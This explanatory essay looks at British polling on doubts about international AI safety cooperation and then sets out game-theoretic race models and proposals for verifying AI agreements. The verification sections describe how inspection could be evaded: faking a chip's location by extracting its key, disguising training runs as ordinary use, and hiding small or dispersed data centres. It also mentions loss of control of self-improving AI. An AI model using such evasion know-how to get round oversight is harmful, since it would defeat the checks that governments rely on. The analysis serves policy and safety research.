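# Public doubts about international cooperation on AI safety and support for a British lead

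## The British finding and what it measures

Most people in the United Kingdom doubt that countries can work together on AI safety, and most also want Britain to take a leading role in it. *Navigating the AI Transition*, a briefing published in February 2025 by the British arm of the polling company Ipsos, reports that "despite doubts about international cooperation on AI", the public has "a desire for the UK to take a leading role".

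AI safety here means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether people misuse them (for example, to break into computer networks or help make weapons) or the systems act in ways that their developers did not intend and cannot easily stop. One country's rules only partly protect its people, because anyone with an internet connection can use a model built in another country, and because a company or government that slows down to take precautions may fall behind a foreign rival that does not.

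It seems odd to want Britain to lead a joint effort on AI safety while expecting that effort to fail. Any explanation should start with what Ipsos asked and what people may have meant by their answers.

### Where the numbers come from

The figures behind the sentence in the briefing are in an earlier Ipsos report, *Public Trust in AI* (September 2024). In its chapter on regulation, Ipsos wrote that 58% of the public were sceptical that countries can effectively work together on AI safety, and that 7 in 10 believed the UK should take a leading role "in addressing these issues". Ipsos gave no figures for the sentence in the briefing itself or in *Trust or bust*, an article on the government's AI plans that repeats it almost word for word.

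Ipsos did not print the question behind either figure, the answer options or the share of people who said "don't know", or say which survey the figures came from. The 2024 report draws on two surveys, one of 5,098 UK adults aged 16 and over between 14 and 20 September 2023, and one of 5,150 between 21 and 27 March 2024. The two figures probably come from the earlier survey, because the neighbouring figures on the page do. The page's only sample description also refers to September 2023, though it belongs to a different question, on whether regulation is keeping pace with technology. But the charts Ipsos released from that survey, in *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), include nothing on whether countries can cooperate or whether Britain should lead. Neither does Ipsos' web summary of the 2024 report, *People are uncomfortable with AI replacing human judgement for high-stakes decisions*, which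 covers both surveys.

The date matters because Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. A sceptic answering that September would have been guessing about a diplomatic effort that had hardly begun, while one answering in March 2024 would have been closer to giving an early judgement of it. Either way, the answers were between 11 and 17 months old when Ipsos summarised them in 2025, and are now more than two and a half years old.

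The missing question wording matters more. "Sceptical" might cover everyone who chose "not very confident" or "not at all confident" on a scale, or everyone who agreed with a ready-made statement that countries will fail to cooperate. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are given. The wording also matters for the 7 in 10, because it is easy to agree that one's country should take a leading role in something worthwhile, especially if the statement mentions no cost.

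The 42% who were not sceptical are also hard to interpret. On the regulation questions that Ipsos did publish, about a quarter of people answered "don't know". If 24% did so here, only about 18% of the public were confident that countries can work together. If Ipsos offered no such option, the confident share could be as high as 42%.

The word "despite" suggests that the same people hold both opinions, and many of them must. If 58% of the public are sceptical and 70% want a British lead, the two groups add up to 128%, so at least 28% of the public belong to both. The overlap could be as large as 58%, so between about half of the sceptics (28 out of 58) and all of them want a British lead. Without separate figures for how sceptics and non-sceptics answered the question about a British lead, nobody can tell whether sceptics are more or less likely than everyone else to want one.

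Ipsos also changed its wording. In 2024 it described doubts about cooperation on AI *safety*, and recommended that Britain work with other countries on a shared approach and take the lead in promoting safety. In 2025 it described doubts about cooperation on AI, in a response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a government programme of investment, skills and support for home-grown AI companies intended to make Britain a global leader in the technology. Readers of the 2025 sentence could therefore easily mistake a wish to lead on safety for a wish to lead in the industry.

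### The September 2023 baseline

The September 2023 survey is more reliable evidence because Ipsos published its questions and the full range of answers. In one question, Ipsos asked whether "too much, too little or the right amount is being done" to regulate the development and use of AI, and people answered separately for three kinds of actor.

| Who is regulating | Too little | Right amount | Too much | Don't know |
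|---|---|---|---|---|
| International governments working together | 64% | 9% | 3% | 24% |
| The UK government | 60% | 13% | 3% | 24% |
| Technology or social media companies | 57% | 15% | 6% | 21% |

On a separate question, 59% thought AI regulation in the UK was developing more slowly than the technology. Another 11% thought the two were developing at the same pace, 3% thought regulation was developing faster, and 26% did not know.

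The 64% who said "too little" were criticizing what governments had done together so far, not forecasting what they would do. Someone might give that answer because they think the task is hopeless, or because they think governments could do much more if they tried. The figure does suggest that people want joint action, and it is the closest measure of that wish that Ipsos published from these two surveys. But the three "too little" figures lie within seven points of one another, so people may have been expressing one general opinion each time, that nobody is doing enough.

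Only 25% of respondents said they knew at least a fair amount about AI. Just over half (52%) saw it as more of a risk than an opportunity for national security, while 19% thought it likely to lead to human extinction and 54% thought that unlikely. In Ipsos' 2024 report, the uses that made people most uncomfortable were political targeting and fake images or voices of famous people. So if the unpublished question used the phrase "AI safety", some respondents may have thought of deepfakes and others of war. Countries might find it much easier to cooperate on one than on the other.

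### Why the panel matters

Both surveys used a probability panel, whose organisers recruit members at random from the whole population. Ipsos posts invitations to randomly selected addresses and gives a tablet and a free data connection to people who are not online. Every household therefore has a "known and non-zero chance" of selection, according to the technical note to Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI*. Statisticians need this to generalise from a sample to a population and to estimate the likely error.

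Many online polls instead draw on people who chose to sign up, and the pollster then weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. Weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody has measured, and interest in technology may well be one. This is a bigger worry for AI than for most topics, because Ipsos found that people who know more about AI also trust it more and use it more. About two thirds of adults in the September 2023 survey never used generative AI at home, and a panel of keen internet users could easily include too few of them.

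Random recruitment has limits, because many households never answer the letter and those that do may differ from those that don't. But with 5,098 respondents, the usual margin of error on a figure like 58% is about 1.4 percentage points either way, or somewhat more after weighting. Sampling error this small is not a serious reason to doubt the British finding, but the unpublished questions are.

### Four attitudes that polls can mix up

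People can hold at least four separate attitudes here:

- Support for cooperation is wanting countries to act together on AI safety, whether or not one thinks they will.
- Expectation of cooperation is a belief about how likely countries are to agree on AI safety and keep to the agreement.
- A wish for a national lead is wanting one's own country to take the initiative.
- Trust in government is confidence that the people in office would do the job properly.

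Carol, an invented respondent who runs a shop in Hull, wants countries to agree that companies must test their most powerful AI systems before releasing them. She does not expect this to happen, since she thinks the United States and China distrust each other too much to sign an agreement or keep to one. She still wants Britain to push for one, because a small chance of success seems worth a minister's time and some precautions would do good even if Britain took them alone. She has no faith in the present government to handle any of this well.

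Carol's four answers are consistent. She has said what would be good, what she expects to happen, what Britain should do and what she thinks of the people who would do it. A pollster would class her as a pessimist after asking only what she expects, but as an enthusiast after asking only about Britain's role. If the United States and China signed a treaty next month and kept to it, her expectation would rise, but her other three answers could stay the same.

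The 2025 sentence combines an expectation with a wish for a national lead, but doesn't mention trust or support for cooperation. In March 2024, Ipsos found that only 28% of people trusted the UK government a great deal or a fair amount to use AI responsibly, and 30% to use it safely. Trust in hospitals was about twice as high. Ipsos gives the base for these figures as 2,506 adults in work, and the question was about the government's own use of AI, not its ability to lead other countries. Even so, when 7 in 10 want Britain to lead and about two in three have little or no trust in its government's handling of AI, many people probably share Carol's combination of views.

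### Four meanings of "lead"

Ipsos took the 7 in 10 as a sign that people want Britain "to set a global example in AI governance". That is one possible reading. A country can take a lead on AI in at least four ways:

- It can convene, which means bringing other governments together and trying to get them to agree, as Britain did with the 2023 summit.
- It can legislate first, putting binding rules on AI companies at home in the hope that other countries will copy them.
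- It can supply expertise that others rely on. The AI Security Institute, a body that the British government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models.
- It can build the most advanced systems itself, or have companies on its soil that do. People in the field call such systems frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time.

Leading on AI regulation and leading in the AI industry do not always go together. A country that legislates first may become a less attractive place to build AI, so a country that wants to host the leading companies may hesitate to regulate them.

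Polls that use the same word can therefore seem to clash when they do not. In the same month as the briefing, for Ipsos' *Britons Divided on AI's Impact as UK Government Aims for Global Leadership*, the company interviewed 2,248 online adults aged 18 to 75. Some 48% thought it unlikely that the UK would become the world leader in AI, and 15% thought it likely. When the question was about becoming *one of* the world's leaders, 37% said unlikely and 22% likely. This is a forecast, most naturally about technology and industry, and it is quite compatible with a wish for Britain to lead on safety. (Ipsos does not describe this sample as a probability panel, and it leaves out people over 75 and people who are not online, so the percentages are not strictly comparable anyway.)

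Ipsos' *AI Tracker* (2025) comes closer to measuring whether people want Britain to build AI. In June 2025, 47% of 3,727 British adults wanted the government to prioritise a "sovereign AI system" that the UK would own, operate and govern, even if this took more time and money. Another 32% preferred that the government help people and businesses use the leading tools from around the world. But owning a system is not quite the same as building the best one. In the same survey, three in five wanted the government to prioritise a more cautious approach to adopting AI, which fits poorly with racing to build the most advanced systems.

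How puzzling the British finding is also depends on what people took a British lead to mean. Convening works only if other countries turn up and agree to something, so anyone who doubts that this will happen has some reason to expect a convening lead to disappoint. But Britain can pass its own laws, train its own experts and build its own systems whether or not other countries cooperate. Someone who wants that kind of lead may want it because they doubt that other countries will act, rather than despite that doubt.

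## The case that countries will not cooperate on AI safety

Many specialists share the doubts of the 58% whom Ipsos found sceptical. They mostly doubt that the United States and China, home to the leading AI companies, will reach a binding agreement. Such an agreement would stop a government or a company from doing something it would otherwise do.

### What the sceptics argue

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the hardest line, in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They put the chance that any treaty would limit cutting-edge work in autocratic countries at "essentially zero". They argue that China wants a treaty because it intends to cheat, since American law would hold American companies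 to the terms while the Communist Party made sure that Chinese companies ignored them. They also argue that China wants one because it is behind in both AI models and the chips that run them, so a rule that slowed everyone would help it catch up. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China those chips.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reach a similar conclusion about treaties from a very different starting point. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they warn that people would probably lose control of AI systems that began doing AI research by themselves at full speed, but they think a voluntary halt would fail. Its supporters want countries to pause once AI shows dangerous abilities such as hacking, but armed forces want those abilities. If rival countries could not check on each other, each would continue its own work for fear that the other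 was continuing in secret. They would rely instead on the threat of sabotage, because a government that knows its rivals can disable a threatening AI project has a reason not to start one. They see a place for inspections, but only alongside that threat.

"We totally reject global governance of AI," said Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI policy should be local because people's needs are local, that international efforts are either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination, and that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts out poorer countries. The United States still joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the summit's declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI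 Impact Summit*, so it evidently objects to global governance but not to every joint statement.

Kevin Allison, a senior fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, made the most testable forecast. Days before the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026, Allison wrote in *AI Safety* (2026), a set of comments by Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, that there was no realistic path to an AI agreement and that the best one could hope for was "a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks". The two governments then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. This is very close to what Allison predicted. The two governments have since gone a little further. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Trump and Xi had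 agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That principle covers only how armed forces use AI and does not limit how fast anyone builds it.

### Two games that are easy to confuse

The sceptics disagree about what the two countries want, and a small example shows why this matters. Suppose two countries must each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI development or to race. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. A country that shows restraint while its rival races gets 0. The payoff for racing while the rival shows restraint is not yet specified.

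| Own choice | If the other restrains | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Suppose the missing number is 5. A country whose rival holds back gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. A country whose rival races gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both countries race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

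Now suppose a country that races while the other holds back gets 3, perhaps because it may still lose control of what it has built. Each country then does better to hold back if it expects the other to do so, but still does better to race if it expects the other to race, which makes this an assurance game. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, restraint yields 4*p* on average and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, so restraint is better when *p* is more than two thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60% should race (2.6 against 2.4), and one that puts it at 70% should hold back (2.8 against 2.7).

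Doubt about the other side decides the outcome only in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Preventing the race would require changing the payoffs, which people hope to do through repeated dealings and verification (checking that the other side is complying). In the assurance game, two governments that would both prefer restraint may still race because each thinks the other is only 60% likely to hold back. Each will then take the other's racing as proof that its doubt was justified.

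Dodge and Hochberg describe something like a prisoner's dilemma, at least on the Chinese side, since they think China would gain most by cheating on a rival that kept its word. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention both the temptation (armed forces want the dangerous abilities) and the fear (each side suspects secret work). *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as an assurance game, because the race would be so dangerous that even self-interested states should prefer an agreement to control it. Kratsios' position fits neither game. If safety rules bring mainly bureaucracy, mutual restraint may be worth less to a country than mutual racing, say 1 instead of 4. It would then race, and would not regret that the other country did too.

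The two countries may also have different payoffs. Suppose one gets 5 for racing against a restrained rival and the other gets 3. The first will race whatever the second does, and the second, if it realises this, should race as well. One government that badly wants to win can therefore prevent cooperation, even if the other would hold back once reassured that its rival would too. The government that wants to win could be the one in front, which would give up its lead by stopping, or the one behind, which could use the pause to overtake in secret.

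### A race in which safety costs speed

In the payoff table, restraint is all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models competitors who each choose how much safety to give up. The competitors in the model are teams of developers, but the same reasoning applies to countries.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

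A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all start out equally safe. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e* from having built it. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε*se*/μ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε, but this only matters to the team if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*.

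At first the benefit may be larger than the cost, so every team makes the cut, then another. As safety falls, winning is worth less, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. The cutting stops when benefit and cost are equal, at *s* = μ/(*en*). (If μ is at least *en*, the first cut isn't worth making and everyone stays completely safe.)

For two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and μ = 1, the race works like a prisoner's dilemma. Both teams reduce safety to *s* = ½, which means a 50% chance of disaster. Each has an expected payoff of ¼, compared with ½ if both had stayed completely safe. Neither stays safe, because even a team that was sure of its rival's precautions would gain by reducing its own.

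Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when all of them know everyone's. With μ still at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
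| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, because a team has little reason to worry about the safety of an AI it probably won't build. But more teams can make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

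Surprisingly, knowing how capable each team is can make a race more dangerous in the model. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. This seems to count against rival governments revealing how capable they are. The model doesn't cover the effect of knowing whether the other side is taking precautions.

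The result depends on a few assumptions, the most important being that skipping precautions makes a team usefully faster. With μ at 2 instead of 1, two bitter rivals who know nothing about each other's capability (or their own) take no risks. The result also requires that the first to finish takes the whole prize. If second place were worth nearly as much, or if the loser could catch up within months, there would be less reason to gamble. The teams are also assumed to know exactly how much danger each skipped precaution adds, which no real developer knows.

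An enmity of *e* = 1 means seeing no difference between a rival's success and a catastrophe. That may look exaggerated, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

Finally, the teams in the model choose separately and cannot make binding promises. Because it leaves out agreements, the model can show what might happen without one, but not that one is impossible. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could build trust, merge their projects or agree not to race to the bottom.

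### Practical obstacles to an agreement

Even governments that wanted an agreement would have trouble writing one that worked.

One difficulty is that AI models are easy to copy, because a finished model is essentially a set of files. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download in January 2025, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Huawei built it into their products within days or weeks, as Dodge and Hochberg point out. A company can also imitate a model without the files by training its own system on that model's answers, which is called distillation. Bessent has accused Chinese companies of stealing American technology this way.

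Building a new frontier model is harder to hide than copying an old one. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would for now need the very largest data centres, which should be distinguishable from ordinary civilian ones. That would change if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far fewer chips. The AI company Anthropic, which would like rival developers to be able to slow down together, is less optimistic, and wrote in June 2026 that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted by Goldstein in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Anthropic added that the incentive to break an agreement quietly would be enormous, because whoever carried on while others paused could take the lead.

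Civilian and military uses of AI also overlap. Dodge and Hochberg write that the same model can draft a legal document, a fraudulent email and a protein design on the same day, and that an inspector would find nothing different to count. (They disclose that an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, largely wrote this part of their paper.) *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concedes much the same, although it favours arms control. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, the R Street Institute, an American think tank, published *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary concluding that the United States should talk to China but sign nothing. Naval treaties could limit warship tonnage, but AI has no equivalent. A research programme that broke the rules would look just like one that kept them, so an agreement would bind only the honest side.

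That goes too far. R Street is right that a model's size is a poor guide to what it can do, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. Computing power comes from physical chips, which people can count. Dodge and Hochberg partly accept this, since their own plan depends on keeping chips away from China. They could fairly answer that refusing to sell chips is easier than checking how a rival uses the chips it has, and even that sometimes fails. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips.

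A treaty between governments would have to restrain the private companies that build AI. Kratsios said that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, about three times the cost of landing on the Moon. Investors who have put up that much money will not welcome a pause. According to Anthropic, a meaningful slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Even companies within one country may struggle to arrange this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, notes that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

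Negotiators may also not know the technology well. R Street complained that China sent diplomats without technical expertise to the talks that began under President Biden, and that President Trump then put the Treasury in charge of the American side. The small number of leading companies makes them easier for governments to supervise, but they answer to rival governments.

AI may also be advancing too fast for countries to agree on limits and set up ways to check compliance. Anthropic pointed out that the arrangements for checking compliance with earlier arms treaties took decades to build, and wrote of AI that "We don't have that long." It reported that the length of the tasks its models could reliably complete alone was doubling about every four months. If that continued, models that could handle a one-hour task at the start of a two-year negotiation could handle a 64-hour task by the end.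 In September 2026 Amodei wrote that progress had become drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His plan for slowing down includes coordination with authoritarian governments, but only "to the extent this is possible".

Governments also disagree about what the danger is. Allison thinks the United States and China define risk differently, and that China's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. Elly Rostoum, a colleague of Allison's, thinks neither side much wants to work together, even on cybersecurity. The two countries agreed in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other, and Rostoum considers that deal more or less over.

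Yet at the White House in September 2026, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). This fits Dodge and Hochberg's view that the country that is behind will want everyone to slow down. Goldstein also suspects that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. They may be right about China's motives, but on this reading China looks untrustworthy whether it refuses an agreement or asks for one, so nothing it says in public could count as evidence that it would cooperate.

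Emily Otto, another of Allison's colleagues, believes the two countries do share one fear. If a self-improving AI system began to go catastrophically wrong, she argues, either government would try frantically to stop it. A government that took this danger seriously would see less to gain from racing ahead alone, and might hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same.

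## The case that cooperation is possible

People who think an agreement is achievable generally argue that rivals such as the United States and China can keep one without trusting each other, as long as each can find out in time whether the other is cheating.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect AI to pose dangers so extreme and widely shared that even enemies would have reason to limit it, as they have limited weapons before. Several of the researchers work at RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US government. They think a near miss or an AI-enabled terrorist attack might persuade governments quickly, but each government would still refuse to hold back if it could not check on the others. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also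 see verification as a way to widen what the two countries could agree on.

Some people whom an agreement would restrain want one to be possible. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that these tools do not exist yet and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. So they claim that countries could make a joint slowdown possible, but not that one is likely.

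### When the game is repeated

The outlook for cooperation is worst in the prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race, but if only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If they play only once, both race. But real governments would decide repeatedly whether to keep to an agreement, so each could punish the other later for cheating.

This threat works better the more a government cares about the future. The discount factor, *d*, is what one unit of payoff in the next round is worth now. At *d* = 0.8, a payoff of 5 is worth 4 now if it comes in the next round, and 3.2 if it comes in the round after that.

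Suppose each country holds back until it catches the other racing, and then races in every round for ever. A country that keeps to the agreement gets 4 each time, which is worth

4 + 4*d* + 4*d*² + … = 4/(1 − *d*).

If it cheats and its rival notices before the next round, it gets 5 once and 2 from then on:

5 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*).

Keeping to the agreement is at least as good as cheating when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sums by 1 − *d* turns this condition into 4 ≥ 5 − 3*d*, so *d* must be at least one third. A government that cheats gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, so even a fairly impatient government should keep to the agreement.

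If the rival takes *k* rounds to notice, the cheat gains 1 in each of those rounds, worth (1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*) in total, and loses 2 in every round afterwards, worth 2*d*ᵏ/(1 − *d*). The loss is at least as big as the gain if 2*d*ᵏ ≥ 1 − *d*ᵏ, or *d*ᵏ is at least one third. At *d* = 0.8, *d*ᵏ is 0.41 for four rounds and 0.328 for five, so the rival has to catch the cheating within four rounds.

| Rounds of cheating before the rival notices | Value of cheating | Value of keeping to the agreement |
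|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | 20 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 20 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 20 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 20 |
| Never notices | 25.0 | 20 |

Even uncertain detection can deter cheating. If the rival has a chance *q* of noticing after each round, one more round of cheating gains 1 and risks, with probability *q*, a loss worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*). At *d* = 0.8 that loss is 8, so a one-in-eight chance of detection per round is enough to deter cheating. Three independent methods, each with a 5% chance of detecting cheating per round, would be enough because their combined chance is about 14%.

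The model's most serious gap is its assumption that a country can always punish a cheat later. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a few rounds of secret racing might put one country so far ahead that nothing its rival did would matter. That country would then get 5 in every round, which is better than getting 4 in every round, however patient it is. Catching it within four rounds would not help if its lead became decisive after two.

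A government that expects the race to end soon also has less reason to protect future cooperation. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the present round will decide the race, its effective discount factor falls from 0.8 to 0.24. That is below one third, so it would cheat even if its rival were certain to notice at once.

The other side may not believe a threat to race for ever, because racing also hurts the country that carries out the threat. If that country did carry it out, a single false alarm would end cooperation for good. Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if both countries race in every round, neither has a reason to stop.

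Still, the model explains why supporters of an agreement put so much work into verification. Verification determines how long cheating can go unnoticed, and may expose it before the cheater's lead is decisive. It would also help in the assurance game, where a government has no reason to race if it can see its rival holding back.

### What inspectors could check

The R Street Institute objected that an AI programme that broke the rules would look just like one that kept them. Most proposals try to get round this by monitoring chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of them for months. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the job into keeping track of new chips, finding hidden ones, and making sure nobody misuses the chips under inspection.

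An inspectorate could register each AI chip at the factory and track it to a data centre, because so few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. To check that a chip stays in its data centre, a trusted server could send it a coded question and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

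Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 such methods by how ready they are and classed timing replies as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no new science. Ansari cites an estimate that this method would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using such methods to enforce export controls first, which would show how well they work before a treaty depended on them.

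But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Registration also comes too late for chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors. That will matter more with time, because China is ordering few American chips while it tries to develop its own, according to Bessent in the interview reported by AsiaOne.

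Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres now, to count the chips and fit cameras that would show if any were removed. Of the six methods that Ansari classes as verification, this is the only one ready to use. It takes a lot of staff, and it misses any site the inspectors don't know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point of any agreement. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling units of a 1,000-chip site look like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government worked to hide it.

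This may not be fatal for now, if *The Manhattan Trap* is right about how large a data centre a superintelligence project would need. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so they would rather track chips than search for buildings.

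Counting a company's chips doesn't show whether it is using them to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one. To prove what it trained, a developer could save copies of the model at intervals during training and record the data it used in between. Inspectors would pick a few intervals at random, repeat those parts of the training, and check whether each one produced the next saved copy.

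Inspectors would then add up the chip-hours. Ten thousand chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors could account for 95% of these, about a million would be unexplained, and they would have to judge whether that was enough for a forbidden training run.

This method could catch a false declaration, but it is far from ready. The inspectors would need a computing centre that both countries trusted not to leak company secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Counters inside the chips would be more thorough. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, or five and a half to eight years in total.

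Devices outside the chips could come sooner, because inspectors could attach them to existing machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record the data traffic of a group of chips, but it is only a design so far. Other devices would measure electricity use. According to Ansari, software has recognised AI training from signs such as power and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to fool it. Researchers have begun to study attempts at deception. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) draws on recordings from an Nvidia chip that include training disguised as ordinary use.

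The first pilots are small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes one on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has an interest in being optimistic. A more independent test may come from another company, Lucid Computing, which has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team decides how to attack that equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

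Until such tools work, inspectors could require a country to switch off any chips they cannot check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes this rule and would have inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off. This would need no new technology, but it would be very expensive for AI companies.

People are the other source of evidence. An engineer who knows about a secret project can report it wherever the chips are, and a country could set up a whistleblower programme immediately. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple and ready to use, but cannot say how well they would work, since a government might choose loyal staff and keep the project small. An engineer in an authoritarian country might also be too afraid to report it. Interviews with staff have much the same weaknesses.

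Intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's permission, but they may struggle to convince third parties because showing the evidence could reveal how they got it.

Staff and spies matter most for detecting forbidden research. A team may need few chips to find a more efficient way to train AI, and its discovery could later make a hidden data centre more dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check for such work, including search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready, and Scher accepts that others may prove undesirable.

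Scher and Thiergart conclude that countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even if they had to do so very soon, because physical access can often make up for immature technology. This is a serious answer to the claim that verification is impossible, but it assumes that leaders badly want an agreement and would let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres, which the sceptics doubt. Koopmanschap and Barten also examine only technical feasibility, and leave out how each government would check the other's enforcement at home.

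Waiting for better tools is also risky, because checking is easiest while dangerous AI needs huge data centres and few factories can make the chips. Ansari thinks this period may end at about the time the more thorough methods become available.

### Why smaller agreements may be easier

A comprehensive treaty would require each country to give up something its rival might secretly keep. Smaller agreements can avoid this problem by covering matters where neither side gains much by cheating.

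Governments could, for example, report AI incidents to each other. If an AI system in one country began attacking computer networks in both, each government would want to know, and would lose little by warning the other. Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite the mistrust.

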